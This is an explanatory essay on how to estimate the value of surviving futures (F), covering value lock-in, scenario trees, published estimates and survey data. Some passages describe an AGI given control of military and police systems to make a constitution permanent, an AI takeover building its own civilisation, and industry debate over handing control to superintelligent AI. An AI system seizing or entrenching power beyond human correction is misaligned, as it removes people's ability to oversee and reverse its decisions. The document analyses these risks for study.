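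Some lock-ins would do the opposite. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to enshrine basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever taking hold. Suppose a civilisation treats digital minds well but has a 1% chance each century of permanently ceasing to do so. After 1,000 centuries, the chance that it still treats them well is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An institution could instead resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. If early lock-in usually took this form and had an average value of 0.3, F in the example would be 0.21, and staying open would be worse than early lock-in.

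In the original example, cutting the chance of early lock-in from 40% to 30% raises F by 0.012, and so does raising the average value of a locked-in future from 0.03 to 0.06. The first figure assumes that lock-in itself makes those futures bad. If the same ruthless people would hold power even without lock-in, preventing it would raise F by less.

A civilisation counted as "open" may also lock in later. If it has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000. The average for the open branch must therefore allow for later lock-ins, which might be better than early ones only because people have had longer to think.

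### How a future could become fixed

Rulers have tried to lock in their values before. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion gradually returned. Finnveden and colleagues attribute past instability to foreign intervention, the deaths of leaders, new technology and domestic rebellion, and argue that advanced AI could weaken all four causes.

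Their main example is an institution that AI enforces. Forethought describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent:

1. It builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goal is to uphold the constitution.
2. It gives this AGI authority over all military and police systems, which also watch for attempts to build disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
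4. It regularly restarts an original copy to check whether the working systems have drifted from their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Two countries could bind each other to a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

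Finnveden and colleagues are confident that such an institution could preserve a detailed record of its values and, with enough military and economic power, defend itself. They are less sure that its values would never drift. An AGI might store its values as humans seem to, in a mix of habits and intuitions that new experiences can shift. To limit drift, the institution could brief several restored copies of the AGI in different ways and have them debate a hard case, or take a majority vote among many systems. It could also forbid any reasoning that might cause doubt, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy. Such a ban would be especially bad for F, because a civilisation that used it could never discover its mistakes.

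Finnveden and colleagues say it seems clearly feasible for a society to stay stable for millions of years, since one on Earth could simply stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. These claims are only about what is possible, so an estimator still has to judge whether anyone would make a society that stable.

Rulers who never die could keep their values in power without any constitution. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But the historical evidence on how much death limits this kind of lock-in is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests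 that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. Immortality may therefore matter much less on its own than combined with an army that cannot rebel.

People could also pass on their values by designing their successors. Forethought thinks that most people under a permanent dictatorship would more likely support it sincerely than secretly hate it, because someone would have designed them to, so the regime would need no surveillance. Designing successors could also lock in values in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and new ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works in the same way, it could stop once parents and companies can choose the moral views of the beings they create.

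Existing people might even make their own values permanent. With precise control over their own minds, religious believers could make their faith immune to evidence, and political extremists could prove their loyalty by making it impossible to undo. Ordinary people might face strong social pressure to do something similar. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to obey them.

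### One dominant power

Competition between countries, companies and ideologies has upset many established orders, and it could end if one group came to dominate the world. Forethought expects that if AI rapidly improves itself, even a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one country or alliance. A dictator might still reflect or give up power, but dictators never have to listen to opposing arguments, and the people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictatorship would also lose the gains from trade between moral views.

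A ruling group could start without all the technology it needs for permanent control. It might be secure for only 10 years, use them to secure another 20, use those to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods cover a little over a million years. If the group has a 95% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving them all is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. At 80% per period the chance is only 2%, so the argument works only if entrenchment is very reliable at every stage, including the first few, when the technology is weakest. Finnveden and colleagues add that a group need not decide at the outset what to lock in. It could first make society stable in other ways and grow surer of its values over hundreds of years, so that lock-in happens gradually.

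Even without one dominant power, the first division of space could last indefinitely if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Settlement could begin early. Forethought estimates that the Sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy.

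The contest for position may begin much nearer to Earth. A November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter discusses why SpaceX's Starship rocket, once flying, could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then shut its rivals out of space. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to become able to dominate space but refrain from using that ability.

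### When competition decides

The future could also take a course that nobody chose. *Will humanity choose its future?* (Assadi, 2025) calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have wanted. Assadi's precedent is the rise of agriculture, which came about through competitive pressure without anyone deciding on it. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* raised an early version of the worry, arguing that evolution could continue towards greater complexity and still eliminate everything we value. He wanted to undermine confidence that undirected evolution leads somewhere good, and was not predicting this outcome.

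Assadi identifies three conditions that could, in principle, stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. Each could also lock the future in. A world government strong enough to end a ruinous race could entrench its own values, and secure borders in space would protect bad owners as well as good ones. Efforts to reduce the danger of either competition or lock-in can therefore increase the other.

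In the two-branch example, unsteered futures belong to the open branch, and they change what its average implies. Suppose competition decides in a third of open futures and leaves them worth 0.01. The open branch can then average 0.15 only if its other futures average 0.22, since

(1/3) × 0.01 + (2/3) × 0.22 = 0.15

If 0.22 seems too high, the 0.15 is the number to lower. The branches also overlap, because competition can end in lock-in. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *value erosion* describes a process, which it credits to Dafoe, in which countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values outcompete the rest.

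### How much this century will settle

MacAskill estimates in Forethought's essay that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures the spread of possible values as their average squared distance from the mean. The estimate is his judgement, not the output of a model, and is based on the mechanisms above and a high chance that AGI arrives in time for them to matter. As a rough guide, he cites Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

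The variance in the future's value has two parts. One part is the variance between the averages that people would expect after learning how this century went. The other is the variance that would remain after they learned this. In symbols, with V for the value of the future and E for the century's events,

Var(V) = Var(mean of V given E) + mean of Var(V given E)

The first term is the amount by which the variance should be expected to fall.

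To continue the example, suppose that S is 0.8 and that a catastrophe leaves a future worth 0. Suppose also that the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.05 for locked-in futures, which average 0.03, and 0.15 for open ones, which average 0.15. For simplicity, assume that this century's events settle everything about a locked-in future but settle nothing about an open one beyond the fact that it is open.

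| Source of variance | Calculation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a catastrophe happens | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.102² = 0.0017 | 10% |
| If not, whether lock-in happens | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.12² = 0.0028 | 17% |
| If lock-in happens, which future it fixes | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0008 | 5% |
| What later centuries decide in open futures | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0108 | 67% |

The first three rows add up to about a third, most of which has nothing to do with catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative and were easy to adjust to match MacAskill's estimate, so they are not evidence for it, but they show what someone who accepts it might believe.

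Very bad futures could change this result, because squaring gives extreme values so much weight. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a future worth −4 would add about 0.017 to the variance, more than everything in the table combined. If such a future would most likely come from a cruel dictator this century, this century accounts for well over half of the variance.

Variance also measures how much is undecided, not how much anyone can control. If chance decides which of two rival powers wins, the result could settle a third of the variance without anyone being able to improve the odds. The share of variance settled early does not change F, which is 0.102 in the example, but it matters for deciding when to act. If nearly everything will be decided in later centuries, people alive then will be better placed to help.

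### Whether effects wash out

Many people doubt that anyone can affect the distant future except by preventing extinction. Civilisation has always kept changing, so the effects of today's choices should fade over thousands of years as later events outweigh them. Extinction, by contrast, can't be reversed. If this is right, F may be low, but nobody alive today can raise it.

MacAskill replies that past change is weak evidence about a future without the causes of that change. A roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in one slot. If rulers stop dying, inventors run out of major discoveries and nobody can invade anyone else, history may settle into a stable state too. He also thinks the framers of the US Constitution may already have had a lasting effect of this kind, if liberal ideas that have survived for over 250 years end up in institutions that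 AI enforces.

He adds that the objection has an implication that most of its supporters would not want. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks that preventing a takeover is good for the long term must judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. Forethought sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while ruling out any judgement about whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. A sceptic could answer that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI's, but if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, human futures can also vary enormously in value.

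These replies make lasting effects plausible, but they do less to show that anyone can tell which effects are good. James Brobin, who also questioned whether the future is good by default, accepts that events this century could have lasting effects but finds little evidence that the effects would be predictably good or bad. For example, immortality could preserve the prejudices of the first generation to have it, or give people enough time to learn from their mistakes.

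Applied to the example, this objection means that locked-in futures should have the same average value as open ones. F would then be 0.15 whatever the chance of lock-in, and the second row of the table would be zero. Lock-in would still determine which future people get, but there would be no reason to hasten or delay it. The objection is strongest for immortality and rules about dividing space, where there are arguments on both sides. It is weaker for dictatorship, because there are specific reasons to expect dictators to be worse than average and to hear fewer good arguments. Anyone estimating F should therefore give each mechanism its own average value instead of treating lock-in as a single event.

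### Decisions to watch

In late 2026, AI companies were arguing about handing authority to superintelligent systems, which could be a lock-in of this kind. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, do this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei said the report blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as designing a drug. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by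 other Anthropic leaders.

How a handover to AI affects the estimate depends on the AI's goals. A handover to a system with worthless goals would be an existential catastrophe and lower S, while one to a system with mediocre goals would lower F. A handover to a wise and benevolent system might raise F more than anything else could. Teslo describes an argument by the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned.

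Suppose a well-aligned AI would produce a future worth 0.9 and a badly aligned one a future worth 0. If the chance of good alignment is one in three, handing over control now has an expected value of 0.3, twice the average of the open branch. But if a few more decades of research would raise the chance to two in three, waiting would have an expected value of 0.6, provided waiting is possible and safe.

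Many in the industry doubt that it is possible. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, says his field has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. As The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, he thinks people hold this view because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good. If he is right, a handover could be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, in which companies give up control one step at a time because each fears falling behind. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no better plan, and that the suggested alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026).

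An estimator should therefore give more weight to whether people can still reverse the decisions they delegate, and to how much of AI development runs without human supervision, than to what executives say they want. Binding agreements between competitors would also matter. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up. A proposal alone should hardly change the estimate. An agreement that rivals could verify, and that covered companies in both the United States and China, would be the kind of coordination Assadi thinks could stop competition from determining the outcome. It should raise the estimated chance that the future stays open, unless the body enforcing it could not be removed.

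## Reaching a number and checking it against published estimates

A scenario tree combines separate judgements about agreement, trade and lock-in into one number. It divides the futures in which civilisation survives into branches and gives each branch a probability and an average value. F is the sum, over all branches, of probability times average value. The tree below uses round numbers to illustrate the method and is not a forecast.

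### An illustrative scenario tree

Suppose there is a 50% chance that something settles the future before people have had much time to reflect. In half of those cases, one group makes its unexamined values permanent, and in the other half, competition leads to an outcome nobody chose. Each of these branches has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

Otherwise, many powers share the future. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they trade without any protection from threats (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30). In the remaining cases, they reflect carefully and institutions protect them from threats. A quarter of these cases produce a near-best future (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05), and the rest produce something much less good (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15).

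The values come from judgements like those in earlier steps. On a fussy view, a group that never looked for the best use of its resources might achieve 0.01. Competition might yield 0.03, about what the five-factor product model gives when nobody aims at the best future. Trade without protection against threats gets 0.10, assuming people carry out enough threats to cancel most of the gains. Trade with protection gets 0.35, roughly the result if people with incompatible linear aims outnumber those with the correct values by two to one. Every branch scores higher on an easygoing view.

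| Branch | Probability | Fussy value | Contribution | Easygoing value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group fixes its unexamined values | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.0750 |
| Competition decides | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0075 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |
| Many powers trade without protection | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0300 | 0.80 | 0.2400 |
| They reflect and are protected | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.0525 | 0.90 | 0.1350 |
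| Near-best future | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Total (F) | 1.00 | | 0.1375 | | 0.6475 |

F is about 0.14 on the fussy view and 0.65 on the easygoing one. Both columns use the same probabilities, so the almost fivefold difference comes entirely from moral disagreement.

On the fussy view, the two best branches have a combined probability of 20% but contribute 0.0975 of F's 0.1375, or about 71%, so most of the effort in estimating F should go to those two. Doubling the value of the two worst branches would add only 0.01 to F. If the other branches' probabilities are rescaled in proportion, raising the chance of a near-best future from 5% to 10% would raise F to about 0.18, and lowering it to 1% would reduce F to about 0.11.

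Under the easygoing view, the focus shifts to the branch in which one group fixes its unexamined values, which accounts for half of the shortfall from 1. The two best branches supply only 28% of the total.

Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue against seeking personal power. Suppose nobody's values would converge even under good conditions, and the future is heading for a hundred-millionth of the value you could achieve with all the power. Multiplying your own power by 100 would then add about a millionth of that value. If humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly converge, the future is worth much more, and a career spent improving it could plausibly add more than a millionth. So possibilities in which the future goes well can deserve more weight in a decision than their probability alone would justify.

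The tree leaves out two possibilities that could change the result. It includes a near-best future only when many powers share control, although a single wise ruler might also produce one. It also has no branch for futures worse than extinction. On the fussy view, a 1% chance of a future worth −4 would reduce F to about 0.10, and a 3.3% chance would reduce it to roughly zero.

### Mean, median or threshold

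F is a mean, so it can be far from the typical outcome. On the fussy view, a surviving civilisation has an 80% chance of doing worse than 0.14 and only a 5% chance of reaching a mostly-great future, one worth more than 0.5. Half of the probability lies at 0.03 or below and half at 0.10 or above, so the median could be anywhere between those values. The usual convention is to take the midpoint, 0.065.

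Anyone choosing between actions, or comparing F with the chance of survival, needs the mean, because it counts rare futures in proportion to how good or bad they are. The median is better for describing what a surviving civilisation will probably be like. Adding a small chance of a terrible future hardly changes the median, so it is steadier than the mean but can fail to reflect the risk of disaster.

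The chance of passing a threshold is useful when an estimator trusts their judgement about which futures are mostly great but not about whether a poor one is worth 0.01 or 0.001. But that chance depends on how finely they divide the tree. Suppose the branch worth 0.35 is an even mix of futures worth 0.6 and 0.1. Splitting it in two leaves the mean unchanged but raises the chance of a mostly-great future from 5% to 12.5%.

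The mean also limits the threshold figure. If no future is worse than extinction, the chance of a mostly-great future can't exceed twice F, because every such future contributes at least half its probability to the mean. Someone who reports an F of 0.05 and a 20% chance of a mostly-great future has therefore made a mistake, unless they also give some probability to futures worse than extinction.

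F, the median and the chance of a mostly-great future would all be close to 1 if every surviving civilisation did almost perfectly. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes a simplified story of this kind, common on the forum LessWrong, in which a very powerful AI either kills everyone or, if people have solved the alignment problem, brings something close to utopia. The essay rejects such a sharp division between outcomes. The further an estimator's view is from that story, the more it matters which figure they report.

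### Direct estimates

Few people have published an estimate of F itself. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put it below 1%. According to Forethought, he raised his estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them in more depth.

The first revision was large because a simple case for pessimism leaves out people who deliberately aim for the best futures. Forethought thinks the arguments count strongly against values of F close to 0. It offers no calculation of the 5% or 10% figures, so the range is MacAskill's judgement after weighing the arguments.

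The fussy tree's 0.14 is slightly above this range but easy to bring within it. Someone who thinks that protection from threats adds nothing would value the fourth branch at 0.10 instead of 0.35, and F would fall to 0.10. If they also ruled out a near-best future and raised the probabilities of the other branches in proportion, F would fall to about 0.06. The match would not independently support MacAskill's figure, because most of the reasoning behind the branches comes from the same essays.

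In 2013, Paul Christiano guessed at a tenfold loss relative to a world run on his own values. If that world would itself fall short of the best feasible future, his guess implies an F below 0.1.

### Sorting futures into bins

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger defined seven kinds of outcome and assigned a probability to each, instead of estimating an average. "Our region" below means the part of the universe humanity could reach before meeting a physical limit or the borders of an alien civilisation.

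| Bin | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling our region with glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse again, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience |
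| Unconscious "meh" | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty region |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Soares gave odds for how the future would turn out if humans never build superintelligence and aliens never overrun them. His odds are about 14% for strong utopia, 68% for weak utopia, 3% for a pretty good outcome, 7% for each kind of "meh" and 1% for weak dystopia, with strong dystopia close to zero. He called the numbers rough and unstable and did not derive them from a model.

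These odds look far more optimistic than MacAskill's estimate, but they don't determine an average, because weak utopia covers such a wide range of values. If strong utopia counts as 1, weak utopia as 0.9 and everything else as 0, the expected value is about 0.75. If weak utopia is worth only 0.01, the expected value is about 0.14, so two people could accept all of Soares's odds and still disagree about F by a factor of five.

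The odds also describe the wrong futures for estimating F, which assumes that advanced AI arrives. Soares and Bensinger considered a world with superintelligence and no misalignment, but they defined it as one where people have solved every problem in aiming AI at what they would ideally want. That definition excludes most of the failures that could lower F, such as rulers aiming a perfectly obedient AI at something mediocre. When a reader asked what "value" meant, Bensinger told them to use their own idea of what is good, so forecasts from different people would not share a scale.

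Even so, the bins are a good way to publish an estimate. They show the probability of futures worse than extinction, and readers can assign a value to each bin and calculate their own F.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys provide many more opinions, but none of those below included a question about F. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked AI researchers and theorists to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good" and 13% to "on balance bad", and split the rest between a neutral outcome and an existential catastrophe.

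These answers do not determine F, because "extremely good" has no fixed place on the value scale. If it means 0.9 and "on balance good" means 0.5, the good outcomes contribute about 0.36 to the expected value of the future. If the two phrases mean 0.01 and 0.0001, the contribution is about 0.002. Someone could reasonably call a future without disease or poverty extremely good for humanity even if it achieved only a hundredth of what was possible.

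Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. So most researchers were far from certain either way. The answers about catastrophe bear on S, but the rest don't measure how far the future would fall short of the best feasible one.

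This survey took place in 2023, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, described the results of the 2024 edition as "coming soon". The *FAQ* also defends the 2023 survey against the charge that worried researchers were more likely to take part. About 15% of those invited responded. The invitation did not mention risk, and people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. This is fair evidence that the survey recorded what researchers believed. It does not show whether those beliefs are accurate, and AI Impacts itself treats the forecasts as rough guesses.

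Bensinger (2021) came closer to asking about lost potential in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, which reports 44 replies from people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future's value was to be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answers were 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

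One respondent pointed out that the phrase could describe either a ruined world or a great future that could have been drastically better. The respondent tried to give an intermediate probability, higher than they would have given for the first meaning alone and lower than for the second. The survey therefore mixes failures of S with failures of F. It also leaves out causes unrelated to AI safety, such as mistaken views about population ethics.

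More recent surveys tend to ask about nearer dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026, in which 57.5% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public.

Some of the panel's answers are relevant to individual steps of an estimate. About 58% of the experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, while the public was almost evenly split between expecting improvement and decline. If the experts are right, careful reflection may be somewhat more likely. But people could become better at making decisions without choosing better goals, and 20 years is short compared with the period F covers.

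### How much weight the published figures deserve

| Source | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2022 | F | Under 1% |
| MacAskill, 2025 | F | 5–10% |
| Christiano, 2013 | Mixed human values compared with his own | About one-tenth |
| Soares, 2022 | Chance of at least 95% of potential value, without superintelligence | About 14% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Chance of drastic loss, for two AI-related reasons | Medians of 20% and 30% |
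| Grace and colleagues | Share of researchers who think good outcomes likelier than bad | 68% |

Only the first two rows measure F, and both come from the same person. Averaging the figures in the table would be meaningless, since some are probabilities, one compares two sets of values and one is a share of respondents.

MacAskill's revision can count in favour of his estimate, because he changed his mind in response to arguments even though this weakened his own case for working on the quality of surviving futures. But those arguments raised his estimate at least fivefold, which suggests that other arguments could change it by as much again. The 5–10% range is therefore too narrow to treat as the limits of reasonable opinion.

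People also start from different assumptions about how value is distributed across possible futures. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* sketches three possible distributions, each favouring a different priority. If there is a real chance of very bad futures, the priority is preventing them. If good futures vary widely in value, it is improving the best ones. If the choice is between extinction and a fairly predictable good future, it is survival. The post reports no strong arguments for any particular distribution and suggests that people probably rely mostly on intuition.

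Forecasters usually correct their intuitions by checking them against events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions with results within about a year and found the median forecast largely accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Errors can show up even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

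Nobody will be able to score an estimate of F in this way within our lifetimes. A good record on benchmarks is some evidence of careful judgement, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can predict what a civilisation will value in a million years, or judge what it ought to value. Estimators can get feedback on some inputs, such as whether competitors keep agreements or whether AI advice changes people's minds. A tree that names those inputs is therefore more useful than a bare number, even if both give the same F.

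### When the expected value may not exist

All these calculations assume that the future has an expected value. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that on some popular moral views it may not have one. These views count lives equally whenever they occur, add up their value and rank risky options by expected value alone.

The difficulty appears in a puzzle called the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoff is 2 if this happens on the first toss, −2 on the second, 8/3 on the third and −4 on the fourth, and the payoffs continue to alternate and grow. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

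1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms sum to about 0.69 when added in this order. Taking one gain and then two losses each time gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which has the same terms but sums to about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. Because no order is the correct one, the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson accepts that one might claim to know that nobody will ever play this game, so he gives a second argument based on a model of the distant future. It begins after the point where present evidence stops telling us anything specific:

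1. Life has spread into separate clusters. As the universe expands, clusters move so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others.
2. In any period, each cluster may die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely as dying out.
3. Total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, added together.
4. The average year might be good or bad.

In this model, making a total 100 times larger makes the chance of exceeding it only about 10 times smaller. Good futures therefore contribute an infinite positive amount to the expected value and bad futures an infinite negative amount, even though every possible future has finite value. The expected value is undefined because subtracting one infinity from the other gives no answer. It stays undefined even if good futures are more likely than bad ones, because both contributions are still infinite.

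The model may well be wrong, since endless expansion could be physically impossible. Wilkinson replies that we don't know it is impossible. Any probability above zero that the model is right leaves the calculation without an answer.

For F, this means that the top half of the fraction disappears while the bottom half remains. The best feasible future is a percentile, and percentiles exist even when averages don't. To see the effect, leave out bad futures and suppose that the chance of a future worth more than v units is 1/√v, for any v of at least 1. The 99.99th percentile is then 100 million units. If an estimator counts every future above some cap M as worth exactly M, the expected value is 2√M − 1, and F depends entirely on the cap:

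| Cap, in units | F |
|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.0002 |
| 10¹² | 0.02 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 200 |

Without a cap, F is infinite, or undefined if equally extreme bad futures are included. The median is still 4 units, and the chance of a mostly-great future is still about 0.014%, wherever the cap is.

Estimators can respond in several ways. On a view that puts a floor and a ceiling on value, the expected value always exists. Someone with a linear view can count only the galaxies humanity could reach and the time their resources could last, but this amounts to choosing a cap and giving no probability to anything beyond it. Estimators can also report medians and thresholds alongside F.

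Wilkinson points out that expected value alone could not rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, or even rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when they lead to identical prospects. He considers this absurd and proposes a stronger theory that can compare such options. Even if it succeeds, a theory that only ranks options would not give a number for F.

### Checking someone else's estimate

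A reader who comes across a published value of F can ask:

- What scores 0, what scores 1, and which futures does the estimate exclude as catastrophes?
- Which value system does it use, and does it give a separate figure for each if there are several?
- Is the number a mean, a median or the chance of passing a threshold?
- How much of the mean comes from the best few branches, and what supports their probabilities?
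- How likely are futures worse than extinction, and how bad are they?
- Would raising the cap on value change the answer?
- Did the estimator reach the number independently, or after reading someone else's?
- What could happen in the next few years that would change it, and by how much?

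## Using the number to compare survival with flourishing

An estimate of F is most useful to someone deciding where the next year of work or the next million dollars should go. They could try to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, which raises S, or to improve the futures in which none happens, which raises F.

### Deriving the model

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Trammell, starts with everything an action might achieve and simplifies in four steps:

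1. Separate the value that arises before 2100 from the value that arises later. For longtermists the later part is so much larger that they can ignore the earlier one.
2. Divide the later part according to whether an existential catastrophe happens this century. If one does, count the future as worth nothing.
3. Divide the remaining futures according to whether civilisation also survives for something like the next billion years. If it doesn't, count the future as worth nothing again, because most of the value would have come later still.
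4. Assume that the chance of this later survival, L, is the same whatever anyone does today.

The first three steps give an expected value of S × L × F, and the fourth makes it possible to drop L, so

expected value ≈ S × F

The first step leaves out the people alive today, billions of whom could die in a catastrophe. Anyone who gives them special weight has an additional reason to raise S. The fourth step isn't strictly true. MacAskill (2026) argues in *Supplement*, a repost of the same text with its notes, that relaxing it would favour work on F, partly because a world that only just avoided one catastrophe is more likely to suffer another.

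### The size of each shortfall

If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, to the future's value. Raising F by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, which is 8 times as much. The gain from S is smaller because a typical surviving future is worth only 0.1, while an improvement in F raises the value of the future in the 80% of cases where civilisation survives.

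A percentage point is a much larger share of one problem than of the other, because S is 20 points below its maximum and F is 90 points below. Forethought therefore prefers to compare equal proportions of each shortfall. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1% raises S by 0.002 and adds 0.0002 to the value of the future. Cutting the shortfall in F by 1% raises F by 0.009 and adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. In general, the ratio is

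S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S))

It is above 1 whenever F is lower than S.

The ratio is the same for solving each problem completely. Removing all risk of catastrophe would increase the future's value from 0.08 to 0.1, while raising F to 1 would increase it from 0.08 to 0.8. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating existential risk this century.

The table shows the three cases that Forethought uses to mark out a reasonable range, along with the example above.

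| S | F | Gain from cutting the risk by 1% | Gain from cutting F's shortfall by 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

Both gains in the last row of Forethought's table are 100 times too large, but their ratio is right. MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end of the range and settle on a ratio of roughly 100.

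A very high ratio partly reflects how little risk is left to remove. When S is 0.99, a 1% cut in the risk prevents a catastrophe in only 1 in 10,000 cases. The ratio also depends on the value system. The illustrative scenario tree gave an F of about 0.14 on a fussy view and 0.65 on an easygoing one. With S at 0.8, the corresponding ratios are about 25 and 2.2.

Survival can be the larger problem for people who expect a catastrophe. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance that misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% unless there is a well-enforced global moratorium. He gave this estimate in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. If S and F are both 0.1, the two problems are equally large, and if S is lower while F stays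 at 0.1, survival is the larger one.

### When survival and flourishing move together

The formula multiplies any increase in the chance of survival by F, the average value of a surviving future. But preventing a catastrophe makes a difference only in worlds where one would otherwise have happened, and those worlds may be worse than average.

Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be in either of two states. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly-run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The overall risk is 20%, and F averages 10% across the two states. Suppose someone learns that a catastrophe would have happened without their work. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are in the badly-run state is

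(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.95

The future they saved therefore has an expected value of

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

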